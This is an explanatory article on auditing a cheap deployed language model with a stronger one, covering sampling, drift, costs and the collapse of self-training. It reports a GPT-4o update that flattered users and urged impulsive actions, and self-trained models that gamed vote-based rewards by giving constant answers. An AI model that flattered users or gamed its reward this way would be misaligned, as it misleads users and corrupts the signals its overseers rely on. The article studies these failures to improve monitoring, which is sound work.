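# Using a stronger model to audit a deployed student model on live traffic

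## What does it mean to audit a deployed model with a stronger one?

Many organisations use a small, cheap language model to answer users and a larger, more capable one to check some of those answers afterwards. This monitoring lets them keep a running estimate of how often the cheap model is wrong, notice when it gets worse, and collect known mistakes to retrain it on.

The cheap model is called the student, a term from distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. The auditor is the more capable model that scores the student's answers, whereas the teacher supplies targets for training. One model can do both jobs, and in the early work one usually did. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system at the Chinese delivery company Meituan in which an outside model does the auditing and the student acts as its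 own teacher after being shown what went wrong.

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, as established by trusted people, an executed outcome or a later event. A deployed model needs an auditor because ground truth comes late or never for most answers. Customers do complain, but *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) points to evidence that explicit feedback is sparse and comes from a small subset of users. Human reviewers are slow and expensive. A stronger model can deliver a verdict on any answer by the next morning, but that verdict is a stand-in for ground truth and is sometimes wrong.

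### One request through the loop

Take an invented online shop whose support assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which the shop audits 1%, or 1,000.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The student replies that the shop will refund her if she returns the lamp within 30 days. Her message is part of the live traffic, the requests that real users send. Unlike a fixed test set, this traffic changes as the customers change. The system logs the conversation, the student's version number, and any documents and tool results the student was given.

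A random draw then puts one request in a hundred into the audit sample. Because the draw follows a known rule, the 1,000 sampled requests can represent all 100,000. A shop that sent its auditor only complaints would find many errors but couldn't tell how common they were across all requests.

That night the auditor reads the case and marks the answer wrong, because the shop cut its return window to 14 days last week. A program then counts the verdicts. If 60 of the 1,000 answers failed, the failure rate is 6%, or about 6,000 bad answers a day, before allowing for chance and the auditor's own mistakes.

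The program also breaks the figure down by slice, meaning a defined part of the traffic such as one language, region or kind of request. The 6% could come from the model failing on 30% of refund questions, which make up a seventh of the traffic, and on 2% of everything else. Slices can also be too small to reveal a problem. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one model for three summarising tasks. Reports of missing information are too rare in any one task to stand out, and only pooling them shows that the errors begin once the input passes a certain length.

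If the failure rate crosses a preset level, the system alerts a person; otherwise the numbers go into a regular report. Someone then looks for the cause. Often, correcting a help page fixes the problem, and the student needs no training. If the student caused the failures, the failed cases go into a training set with checked corrections. The retrained student has to pass a set of tests, then serves a small share of customers alongside the old version, and replaces it if it keeps performing well. The next night's sample comes from the new student's logged answers.

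### Why the stronger model does not answer everyone

Jiang and colleagues give the usual reasons for not deploying a frontier model: it is expensive at scale, it adds delay to every turn of the conversation, and the operator has little control over its behaviour, its update schedule and where the data go.

The price gap is large. In late September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, against $0.10 and $0.50 for the small GPT-6 Luna. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November at $8 and $40, the same price as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. With Luna as the student, GPT-6.2 Astra as the stronger model and some assumed message lengths, the shop's daily bill looks like this:

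| Arrangement | Requests | Tokens in / out per request | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everyone | 100,000 | 1,500 / 300 | $30 |
| Strong model answers everyone | 100,000 | 1,500 / 300 | $2,400 |
| Strong model grades 1% | 1,000 | 2,500 / 500 | $40 |
| Strong model investigates 1% with logs and tools | 1,000 | 40,000 / 4,000 | $480 |

Grading a 1% sample of the traffic with the strong model costs a sixtieth of what it would cost to have that model answer every user. This is still more than the cost of running the student, because the auditor is eighty times more expensive per token.

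The auditor doesn't have to respond immediately, however, and providers charge less for work that can wait. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists rates 30% below standard for background requests that may take two hours and 40% below for those that may take eight. Anthropic halves its prices for large batches that it processes asynchronously. The $40 would fall to $24 with OpenAI's eight-hour discount or $20 with Anthropic's batch discount. Because no customer is waiting for the verdict, the auditor can also spend minutes on a case that the student had to settle in seconds.

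Control over data is harder to keep. The sample contains real customers' messages, including names and addresses, and the auditor often runs on another company's servers. The shop has to remove identifying details before the sample leaves its systems, limit who can read the sample and the verdicts, and delete both on a schedule. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules for the logs at the digital bank Nubank: masked fields, strict access controls, and retention periods that follow the law. The vendor's terms also affect how long data is kept. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, lists a default of 30 days' retention for safety monitoring. Sending out 1% of the traffic exposes far fewer people than sending all of it, but a shop that chose an in-house student for privacy still loses some of that privacy.

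### Three forms of audit

In a comparison audit, the auditor answers the request without seeing the student's answer, and a program compares the two answers. If the answer is a category or an amount of money, the program only has to check whether they match. Two free-text answers can differ in every sentence and both be right, so a person or a model has to decide whether they mean the same thing. A mismatch also doesn't show which model made the error.

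In a grading audit, the auditor sees the request, the student's answer and a list of written criteria, for instance that the reply must state the return window in force that day. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under judgment, C is all the material supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict of the judge J. Whatever is missing from C, the judge has to fill in from its own general knowledge, and about a particular shop it has none. Luo and Gao give the example of an assistant promising delivery to a certain address in three days, which is true for one merchant and invented for another. They also want the judge to see whole conversations, because an assistant that asks twice for the same order number, or contradicts an earlier promise, makes no visible mistake in any single turn.

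A student's answer can mislead a model that grades it, a weakness that comparison avoids. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) had GPT-4 judge chatbot answers to ten mathematics questions, with the answers to each question shown in two orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including at least one where it could solve the problem when asked separately. With a reference solution in the prompt, it failed in 3 of 20. GPT-4 and these rates are long out of date, but when a request has a definite answer, it is still worth having the auditor work it out before seeing the student's, because this takes little compute.

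An investigating audit goes and looks. Suppose the student tells the customer that it has refunded her lamp. The sentence is polite and agrees with policy, and the payment log contains no refund. Neither comparison nor grading would catch this unless someone had thought to include the log entry. You and colleagues describe the investigating judge as a sequence of steps. At step t it holds a state s_t, which is everything it has found so far. It chooses an action a_t, such as a database query, receives an observation o_t, and updates its state:

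s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

After the last step T, the judge gives the verdict ŷ = g(s_T). The extra work helps when the truth of an answer depends on records or outside facts, but it does not improve the judge on every task. You et al. compared five judges of this kind on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, though those benchmarks mostly test which of two texts people prefer, a task with little to look up.

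### What changes after release

A student that passed its tests in March can fail in June because of a change generally called drift. Three kinds of drift matter for the shop.

- The requests change. The shop opens in Portugal, and a tenth of the messages now arrive in a language that the student rarely met in training. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, call this data drift.
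- The correct answers change. The return window shrinks from 30 days to 14. Customers ask the same question in the same words, and yesterday's right answer is wrong. The usual term is concept drift.
- The student or the system around it changes. An engineer shortens the prompt to save money, or a tool starts returning dates in another format. If the shop rents its student, the vendor may also update the weights, and Kellogg and colleagues point out that customers do not always learn of it.

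The auditor can drift too, which makes a steady student look as if it had changed.

Kellogg and colleagues doubt that the first kind works on language models as it did on older ones. A model that predicts sepsis from one hospital's records is fitted to that hospital's patients, so it is bound to decay as the patients change. A general language model isn't fitted to any particular population, and Kellogg and colleagues expect its performance to vary with the prompts, the age of its knowledge and the setting in which people use it. That seems right for a general model used without further training. But a student trained heavily on one shop's past conversations is closer to the sepsis model, so the shop should expect some of the same decay.

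The distinction is also why drift statistics cannot replace an audit. Naveed and colleagues note that teams without ground truth often track shifts in the inputs, or in the mix of the model's outputs, as a proxy for accuracy. But requests can shift a lot without making the answers worse. In the example of the shortened return window, the requests do not shift at all, yet every reply that cites the old rule is wrong.

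### History: from video to text

*Online Model Distillation for Efficient Video Inference* (Mullapudi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used a large model to check and train a small one on live video. The task was to label every pixel as an object such as a person, car or dog. The large model, Mask R-CNN, took 300 milliseconds a frame. The small one took 7 but could not handle every kind of scene. The small model labelled every frame, and the large one ran on between one frame in 8 and one in 64. At each of these checks, the system measured how much the two models' labels overlapped. If the overlap was below a threshold, the small model trained on the large model's labels for that frame, for at most eight steps. If it then met the threshold, the gap to the next check doubled, and if not, the gap halved. The whole system ran 7 to 17 times faster than Mask R-CNN alone.

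Mask R-CNN served here as both teacher and auditor. The published results were also measured against its labels, since nobody could label 1.6 million frames by hand. "Accurate" therefore meant "agrees with Mask R-CNN", and a student would have scored well for copying its mistakes. The researchers knew that it tended to confuse cars, trucks and buses, so they merged the three into a single class. Later systems mostly tried to use resources more efficiently. According to *EdgeMA* (2023), *Ekya* shared out computing power for retraining, *AMS* sampled frames more or less often as the scene changed, and *RECL* kept a library of past students to switch back to. Work on this approach continues. In the standard pipeline that *ECCO* (2025) describes, a camera that detects drift requests retraining from a server, and the server's large model labels the new frames.

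Text had no equivalent of pixel overlap until language models became good enough to grade it. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result gave credibility to using models as judges. But the study measured which answer people prefer, and a customer may well prefer a reply that wrongly promises her a refund.

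### Current practice

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 papers and industry documents on monitoring, with a search that ended in early 2025. The most direct method is to compare predictions with ground-truth labels, but nearly half of the works don't use ground truth. Their tables list only two works that use a comparison audit, which runs a second model on the same task and compares the two models' predictions. They deliberately excluded language models, so the review shows the habits teams bring to the problem more than their current practice.

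For agents built on language models, people still do most of the checking. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% relied on human checks and 52% on a model as judge. Every team in its case studies that used a judge also used human reviewers. These teams sent low-confidence cases to experts, and some also sent a random sample of high-confidence cases. The random sample is needed to catch errors that the judge passed, which reviewers never see if they get only flagged cases. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly found that practitioners want automated evaluation but still rely on intuition, user feedback and experts. At Nubank, model judges score real and simulated conversations before release, and the company evaluates live performance through controlled trials and customer surveys.

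Luo and Gao describe a system at Meta that comes closer to the full loop. Model judges score live business conversations, and a human reviewer labels a sample of them without seeing the judges' verdicts. A second reviewer settles disagreements. Meta had good reason to require blind human labels. When auditors first checked a panel of judges that had been in production for over a year, the panel was no better than chance at spotting failures that were the agent's fault. Repeated audits and revisions later raised its performance well above chance.

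## Why can a model not find these errors from its own training signal?

In self-training, a student model labels or scores its own live answers and then trains on the results. Because the labels come from the student, an error it makes with confidence looks the same as a correct answer. Self-training would still cost less than using a stronger model as an auditor, and it works remarkably well on some tasks.

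Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the target. Suppose a customer of the online shop asks whether she can still return a lamp after 20 days. The return window is now 14 days, so the right answer is "no", but the student gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" only 5%. If a person supplies the label "no", the standard loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and the update pushes the student strongly towards "no". If the label is the student's own top answer, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and the update pushes the student slightly further towards "yes".

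### Pseudo-labels, votes and self-grades

In pseudo-labelling, the student labels examples itself, keeps those on which its confidence exceeds a threshold such as 90%, and trains on them as if a person had labelled them. The threshold filters out low-confidence mistakes, but the lamp answer passes at 95%, and training then moves it closer to 100%. The threshold also discards a question on which the student is split 55 to 45, where a label would teach it far more.

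Rewards for agreement apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's highly rewarded answers more likely. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times. The most common final answer becomes the label, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Write p for the probability that the model gives to its majority answer. If training ran to completion against one round of votes, the new probability would be

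p′ = p·e^{1/β} / (p·e^{1/β} + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous version. With β = 1, a majority of 70% would become 86%, then 95%, then 98%. Actual training takes only part of that step per round. Still, He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each update raises p. The proof makes no use of whether the majority answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives the same end point.

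When the model gives the same wrong answer every time, training often doesn't update it. Common algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for its group. Ding (2026) points out in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that when all the answers in a group are the same, each answer's advantage over that average is zero.

In self-grading, the student reads its own answer and estimates the chance that it is right. This can help when checking an answer is easier than producing one. It doesn't help with a question about the return window, because a student that has learned the old rule will approve a reply that cites it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested self-grading on trivia and science questions with four models. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if the model repeated it in all of 15 further samples. They measured the chance that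 self-grading rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Self-grading scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on errors that varied from sample to sample, and between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a student model answers 100 prompts, each with two possible answers. It is right 80% of the time on each of 70 prompts and 30% of the time on each of the other 30. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. Its self-agreement, the chance that a sampled answer matches its majority answer, is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 77%. If training then moves all probability to the current majority answer on each prompt, the student will always be right on the 70 and always wrong on the 30.

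| Mix of prompts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Self-agreement before | Self-agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mostly right, 30 mostly wrong | 65% | 70% | 77% | 100% |
| 50 mostly right, 50 mostly wrong | 55% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

An operator who watched only self-agreement would report success in both cases. Its starting values differ slightly only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the student gives its majority answer 70% of the time on every prompt, self-agreement starts at 70% no matter how many of the majority answers are right. Accuracy then rises from 58% to 70% if 70% of the majority answers are right, and falls from 42% to 30% if only 30% are.

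In general, let w be the share of prompts with a right majority, a the average size of those majorities, and b the average size of the wrong ones. Training changes accuracy by

w(1 − a) − (1 − w)(1 − b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, it helps only if w is above 60%. The student's samples show how large each majority is but not which majorities are right, so estimating w requires a person or system that knows the answers. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the error in vote-based labels along these lines. One part comes from drawing a limited number of samples, and they can reduce its effects without labels. The other is a bias in the majority itself, which generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

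The damage is also hard to undo. Before training, the right answer to each of the 30 hard prompts appeared in three out of ten samples, where a better judge could have picked it out. After training, it never appears. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study ways to keep a model's answers varied during such training. In their test on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more of the correct ones among the samples but made single answers somewhat less accurate. But they also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking, so it cannot displace a wrong answer that already holds the majority.

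The assumption that training only sharpens the model's existing answer to each prompt seems nearly correct when prompts are trained one at a time. He et al. trained a small model on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, using a reward based on confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

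The example leaves out generalisation between prompts. A model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one changes its answers to others. He and colleagues also trained separately on each of six problems where the best-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training went from wrong to right. Accuracy after training equals the share of prompts with a correct majority answer in the example, but in a real model it can end up well above or far below that share.

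### Language models trained on their own votes

Zuo and colleagues trained models on benchmark questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. On another competition set, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial majority votes, even though the two-answer example implies that it could not exceed that accuracy.

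Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Early in the AIME training, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were spread over so many numbers that most of them also differed from the wrong label, and so correctly received zero reward. This cannot happen when there are only two possible answers, because any answer that differs from a wrong label is right. "Can I still return it?" is closer to the two-answer case than to a competition problem with a thousand possible answers, so a shop shouldn't count on gains of this size.

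Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same 7B model on larger sets of problems and tested it on others. Early on, training on votes worked about as well as training on correct answers. On two of the three training sets, it also matched the best result from correct answers. On the third set, DAPO, which holds about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the vote-based reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Giving a constant answer earns the highest possible reward because the votes always agree. *Co-rewarding* describes a vote-trained model that similarly earns the highest reward by answering "0".

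To try to prevent the collapse, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B with five self-generated rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and strength of regularisation. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to ever shorter answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

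A small training set did prevent collapse. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while in runs on 512 or more the model learned to game the reward. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems picked so that nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. The votes on those problems stayed wrong, but the model still improved on other tests.

Ding offers an explanation for the effect of size. In the simplest version there are two answers, and the model samples three per prompt. If p is the probability of one answer, the average push on that prompt is

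F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is zero at an even split and otherwise favours whichever answer leads. Each of N prompts has its own parameter, which receives a 1/N share of the training. All the prompts also load on one shared parameter that moves every answer the same way, such as a general preference for "yes", and this one collects the signal from all of them. While the leading answers are still below about 79%, a small shared shift towards "yes" strengthens itself through the votes it changes. Once the prompts have settled, the shift dies away. A larger N makes each prompt settle more slowly and gives the shift longer to grow. Collapse sets in above roughly

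N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F₀])

prompts, where δ is the size of the initial random shift, λ the strength of the shared parameter, F₀ the push at the start and F* the largest value that F can take. In one simulation, with prompts that began at 62%, the threshold lay at about 536.

Ding then trained a small transformer to compare sums of digits. No run collapsed when the shared direction was removed, and the collapse returned when it was restored. Generalisation can also protect against collapse. If settling one prompt helps the others settle on their own answers, adding data may stop being dangerous. The theory is weaker at forecasting. Predictions from the network's initial state fell on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, and most of the misses were collapses that the theory had not predicted.

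The student's starting knowledge also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared model families on 1,024 training problems. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining gained from majority votes. A general Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model also failed until the researchers first trained its base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and on reasoning traces with correct final answers, which brought in outside labels.

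Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to hold off the collapse. Setting aside 1% of DAPO with correct answers was enough to show when to stop, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Training also stayed stable when all the votes came from the original model, before any training, or when it used only the easiest third of the problems. These last two methods can work without labels, but they only limit how far the loop can run and don't identify which majority answers were wrong.

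Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science, so we can infer little about a support assistant from their step counts and thresholds. But the argument about confident errors doesn't depend on the subject or the size of the model.

### Older versions of the loop

He et al. trace confidence-based rewards back to work on image and text classifiers, including pseudo-labelling in 2013. Researchers in that field call the typical failure "confirmation bias". A classifier learns its own early mistakes and grows more confident in them, so they pass the confidence threshold again in the next round.

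Model collapse is a related failure that builds up over generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term in 2024. The models lose rare cases first. If one request in 1,000 concerns a gift returned from abroad, a sample of 1,000 generated conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A model trained only on that sample would have no example of the case to learn from, and neither would the models after it.

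A data feedback loop can form without anyone planning it, when a model's outputs end up in its successors' training data. At the shop, staff might paste the student's replies into help articles, and next year's student would train on those articles.

The standard reply is that collapse needs a closed loop, and that real data keeps it open. Shafayat and colleagues cite several proposals of this kind, including work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024 on accumulating real data alongside the synthetic. A rough calculation shows why this helps. Let e₀ be the error rate in the real data, s the share of training data that comes from the previous model, and k the factor by which each generation amplifies the errors it inherits. Then

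e_next = (1 − s)·e₀ + s·k·e

If s·k is below 1, the error rate settles at (1 − s)·e₀ / (1 − s·k). With e₀ = 5% and k = 1.2, it settles at 6.25% when the share of model output, s, is 50%, and at 25% when s is 80%. When s is 90%, s·k is 1.08, so the error rate keeps growing until something else stops it.

"Real" has to refer to the answers here. All the problems in DAPO were real, but the model still collapsed because it was trained on its own labels. Retraining on genuine customer requests paired with the student's own replies therefore doesn't mix in any real data. Shafayat and colleagues also leave open how far findings about model collapse apply to reinforcement learning, where the model does not simply copy its earlier outputs.

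### When users supply the reward

User ratings come from outside the student, but users can only rate what they are able to judge. A customer who is wrongly told that she has 30 days to return her lamp is pleased and may press thumbs-up. She learns that the answer was wrong when the shop refuses her refund, and by then her rating may already be in the training data.

This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In its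 early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong.

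The user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to share the new reward's weakness. A good result there added little independent evidence. OpenAI's account describes a model that got worse while users in the trial appeared to prefer it, but it does not isolate how much the ratings contributed to the change in behaviour.

### Can signals without labels replace the audit?

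Without self-training, an operator could still try to monitor the student without outside verdicts by tracking its confidence, the consistency of its answers or shifts in the requests. Şenol (2026) tested several such signals in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, using 100-turn conversations. Each turn reported events such as a delivery or a payment and asked a question about the current state, while a program computed the right answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never got harder. When the program replaced the history with a correct summary of the state, accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 points higher.

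Şenol collected the full set of repeated samples for only one model, GPT-4o-mini. Its scores moved as follows:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: repeated replies resemble each other | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: successive steps don't contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency: repeated answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Consistency fell only late, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong state can reason from it coherently and repeatably. Standard change detectors, applied to these measures with a limit on false alarms, gave no early warning that was reliable across models. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all much weaker than today's, and the tasks were bookkeeping exercises. The size of the drop may therefore not apply to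 current student models.

Tan and colleagues found similar results on a different task. They tested semantic entropy, a popular measure of how much the meaning of an answer varies between samples. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing. In larger models, the varying errors became much rarer, while the self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern holds, consistency checks will catch a smaller share of mistakes as students improve.

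Input drift, as the shortened return window showed, misses errors that arise without any change in the requests.

These signals still have uses. Where errors vary between samples, disagreement is an easy way to find answers that deserve a second look. A shift in the requests, such as the arrival of Portuguese, shows the operator where to audit more closely. Some of the collapses above would also have been visible without labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the self-assigned reward and the distance from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell, and a student that gives every customer the same answer is easy to spot. High agreement alone does not reliably indicate collapse, though, since He and colleagues' stable run on 32 problems also reached nearly full agreement.

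Self-grading works better when the student has a simpler way to check an answer than to produce it. He et al. tested this on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The right combination is hard to find but can be checked with a line of arithmetic. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B that graded itself improved from just over 60% to more than 80% on new puzzles. The untuned version improved with only one of two grading prompts. The shop has a few tasks like this, such as checking that a quoted refund matches the order total. But the student has to look up whether the return window is still 30 days.

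A second model can help catch errors of that kind because it tends to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a detector on labelled examples to spot a smaller Qwen model's self-consistent errors from that model's internal activity. Adding Llama3.1-70B's activity as it processed the same answers raised the detector's score on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88. Errors that both models make consistently are still hard to catch this way.

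## How much traffic must be scored, and how far can the score be trusted?

The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many answers the auditor scores, and hardly on how much traffic the student handles. But scoring more answers doesn't remove the auditor's mistakes, which need a separate correction. We first assume that the online shop's auditor is perfect.

If the student answers 92% of requests correctly and the auditor scores a random 1,000 answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

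√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.7 percentage points. Halving this margin takes four times as many audits. The shop would need about 2,800 audits for a margin of 1 point and 11,300 for half a point. The formula doesn't include the shop's 100,000 daily requests, so a company with 10 million would get the same margin from 1,000 audits.

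Failure rates are harder to estimate for small slices of traffic. A slice with 1% of the traffic gets 10 audits a day. Even if the student fails on a fifth of the slice's requests, there is a 38% chance that a day's audits will find one failure or none. A month of audits would narrow the margin of error to about 4.5 points, but by then about 6,000 customers would have received a wrong answer.

### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

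In stratified sampling, the shop fixes the number of audits for each slice in advance. Suppose it gives 200 of its 1,000 audits to the small slice and 800 to everything else, and finds 60 failures in the first group and 62 in the second. The unweighted failure rate is 122 in 1,000, or 12.2%, which is far too high because the small slice is overrepresented in the sample. One in five requests in that slice was audited, so each failure found there stands for 5, while each failure found elsewhere stands for 99,000/800, or about 124. The weighted total is about 7,970 failures in 100,000 requests, or 8.0%.

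The new split cuts the small slice's margin from about 28 points to about 6, and widens the overall margin only from 1.7 points to 1.8. That is a very good trade for a business that has to monitor several small groups of customers.

An operator who cares only about the overall figure can use Neyman allocation, which audits each slice in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. If refund questions make up a seventh of the traffic and fail 30% of the time, while everything else fails 2% of the time, refunds get 35% of the audits instead of 14%. The overall margin falls from 1.47 points under simple random sampling to 1.15. Nobody knows the true standard deviations in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that estimates them from the model judge's scores. But Neyman allocation does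 little for tiny slices. It would give the 1% slice above only 17 audits in 1,000, so the shop would still have to set a minimum by hand.

Risk-weighted sampling gives every request its own chance of an audit, for instance a higher one if the reply promises money. Let π_i be that chance for request i, let e_i be 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it passes, and let T be the number of requests. The estimated failure rate is

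(1/T) × Σ e_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the audited requests. A request with a 1% chance enters the sample one time in a hundred and then counts a hundredfold, so on average it counts once. The shop therefore has to record each probability when it draws the sample.

Every request also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that the auditor never scores. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) ensures this by mixing some uniform sampling into its risk-based probabilities. Very small chances are valid but make the estimate noisy. On a day with 100,000 requests, one sampled failure that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection raises the estimated failure rate by one percentage point.

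A sample of suspicious answers, like a sample of complaints, can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. If the shop audits 1,000 flagged answers out of 100,000 and 400 fail, the failure rate across all 100,000 could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.4%. The shop also can't infer a trend from the number of failures, because a change in the flagging rule changes how many the audit finds. It can still fix the mistakes it finds, but it should exclude these audits from its error-rate estimate.

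### Should the auditor look where the model is uncertain?

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed spending a limited labelling budget on the items where a prediction model is uncertain, and relying on its predictions elsewhere. In the shop's case, a cheap program would first guess how likely each answer is to be wrong. Write f_t for that guess, y_t for the auditor's verdict (1 for a failure) and π_t for the chance of an audit, and let ξ_t be 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if not. The estimated failure rate is

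(1/T) × Σ [ f_t + (y_t − f_t) · ξ_t / π_t ]

The estimate uses the guess for every request and adds a reweighted correction for each audited one. It is most precise when π_t is proportional to the typical size of the guess's error. Since that size is unknown, Zrnic and Candès predict it from past cases. As a safeguard, they average the resulting probabilities with a constant rate.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the published code on the same post-election survey and varied only the mix. With the same label budget, a constant rate that ignored uncertainty gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mix. They saw a similar pattern on two other real datasets and a synthetic one.

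They also analysed rules that can learn from past items but set the rate without looking at the current one. A learning algorithm that tries to minimise the variance under such a rule ends up at the highest constant rate the budget allows. In their experiments, this algorithm matched the uncertainty-based scheme on all four datasets. Both did better than a baseline that sampled uniformly and never updated its prediction model, so most of the gain seems to have come from improving the predictions rather than from choosing what to label.

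This analysis doesn't rule out gains from looking at the current item, and a reliable uncertainty score should help, but reliable scores are hard to get. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that sampling based on inaccurate scores can give noisier results than uniform sampling. They propose a way to combine the two that never does worse than uniform sampling.

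The student's own confidence, the most obvious score for choosing which requests to audit, is a poor choice because it rarely selects confident errors. When one is sampled, its large weight makes the estimate jump. A random sample with a minimum number of requests from each important slice of traffic is a better default.

### What an imperfect auditor reports

Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the auditor passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. If θ is the student's true accuracy, the share of answers that the auditor passes is on average

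p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose q₁ is 0.97, q₀ is 0.80, and 920 of 1,000 audited answers are right. The auditor passes about 892 of the right answers and fails about 28. It fails 64 of the 80 wrong answers and passes 16. The measured accuracy is therefore 90.8% instead of 92%. About 30% of the answers the auditor fails are actually right, which matters if those answers are used for training.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

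true accuracy = (observed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

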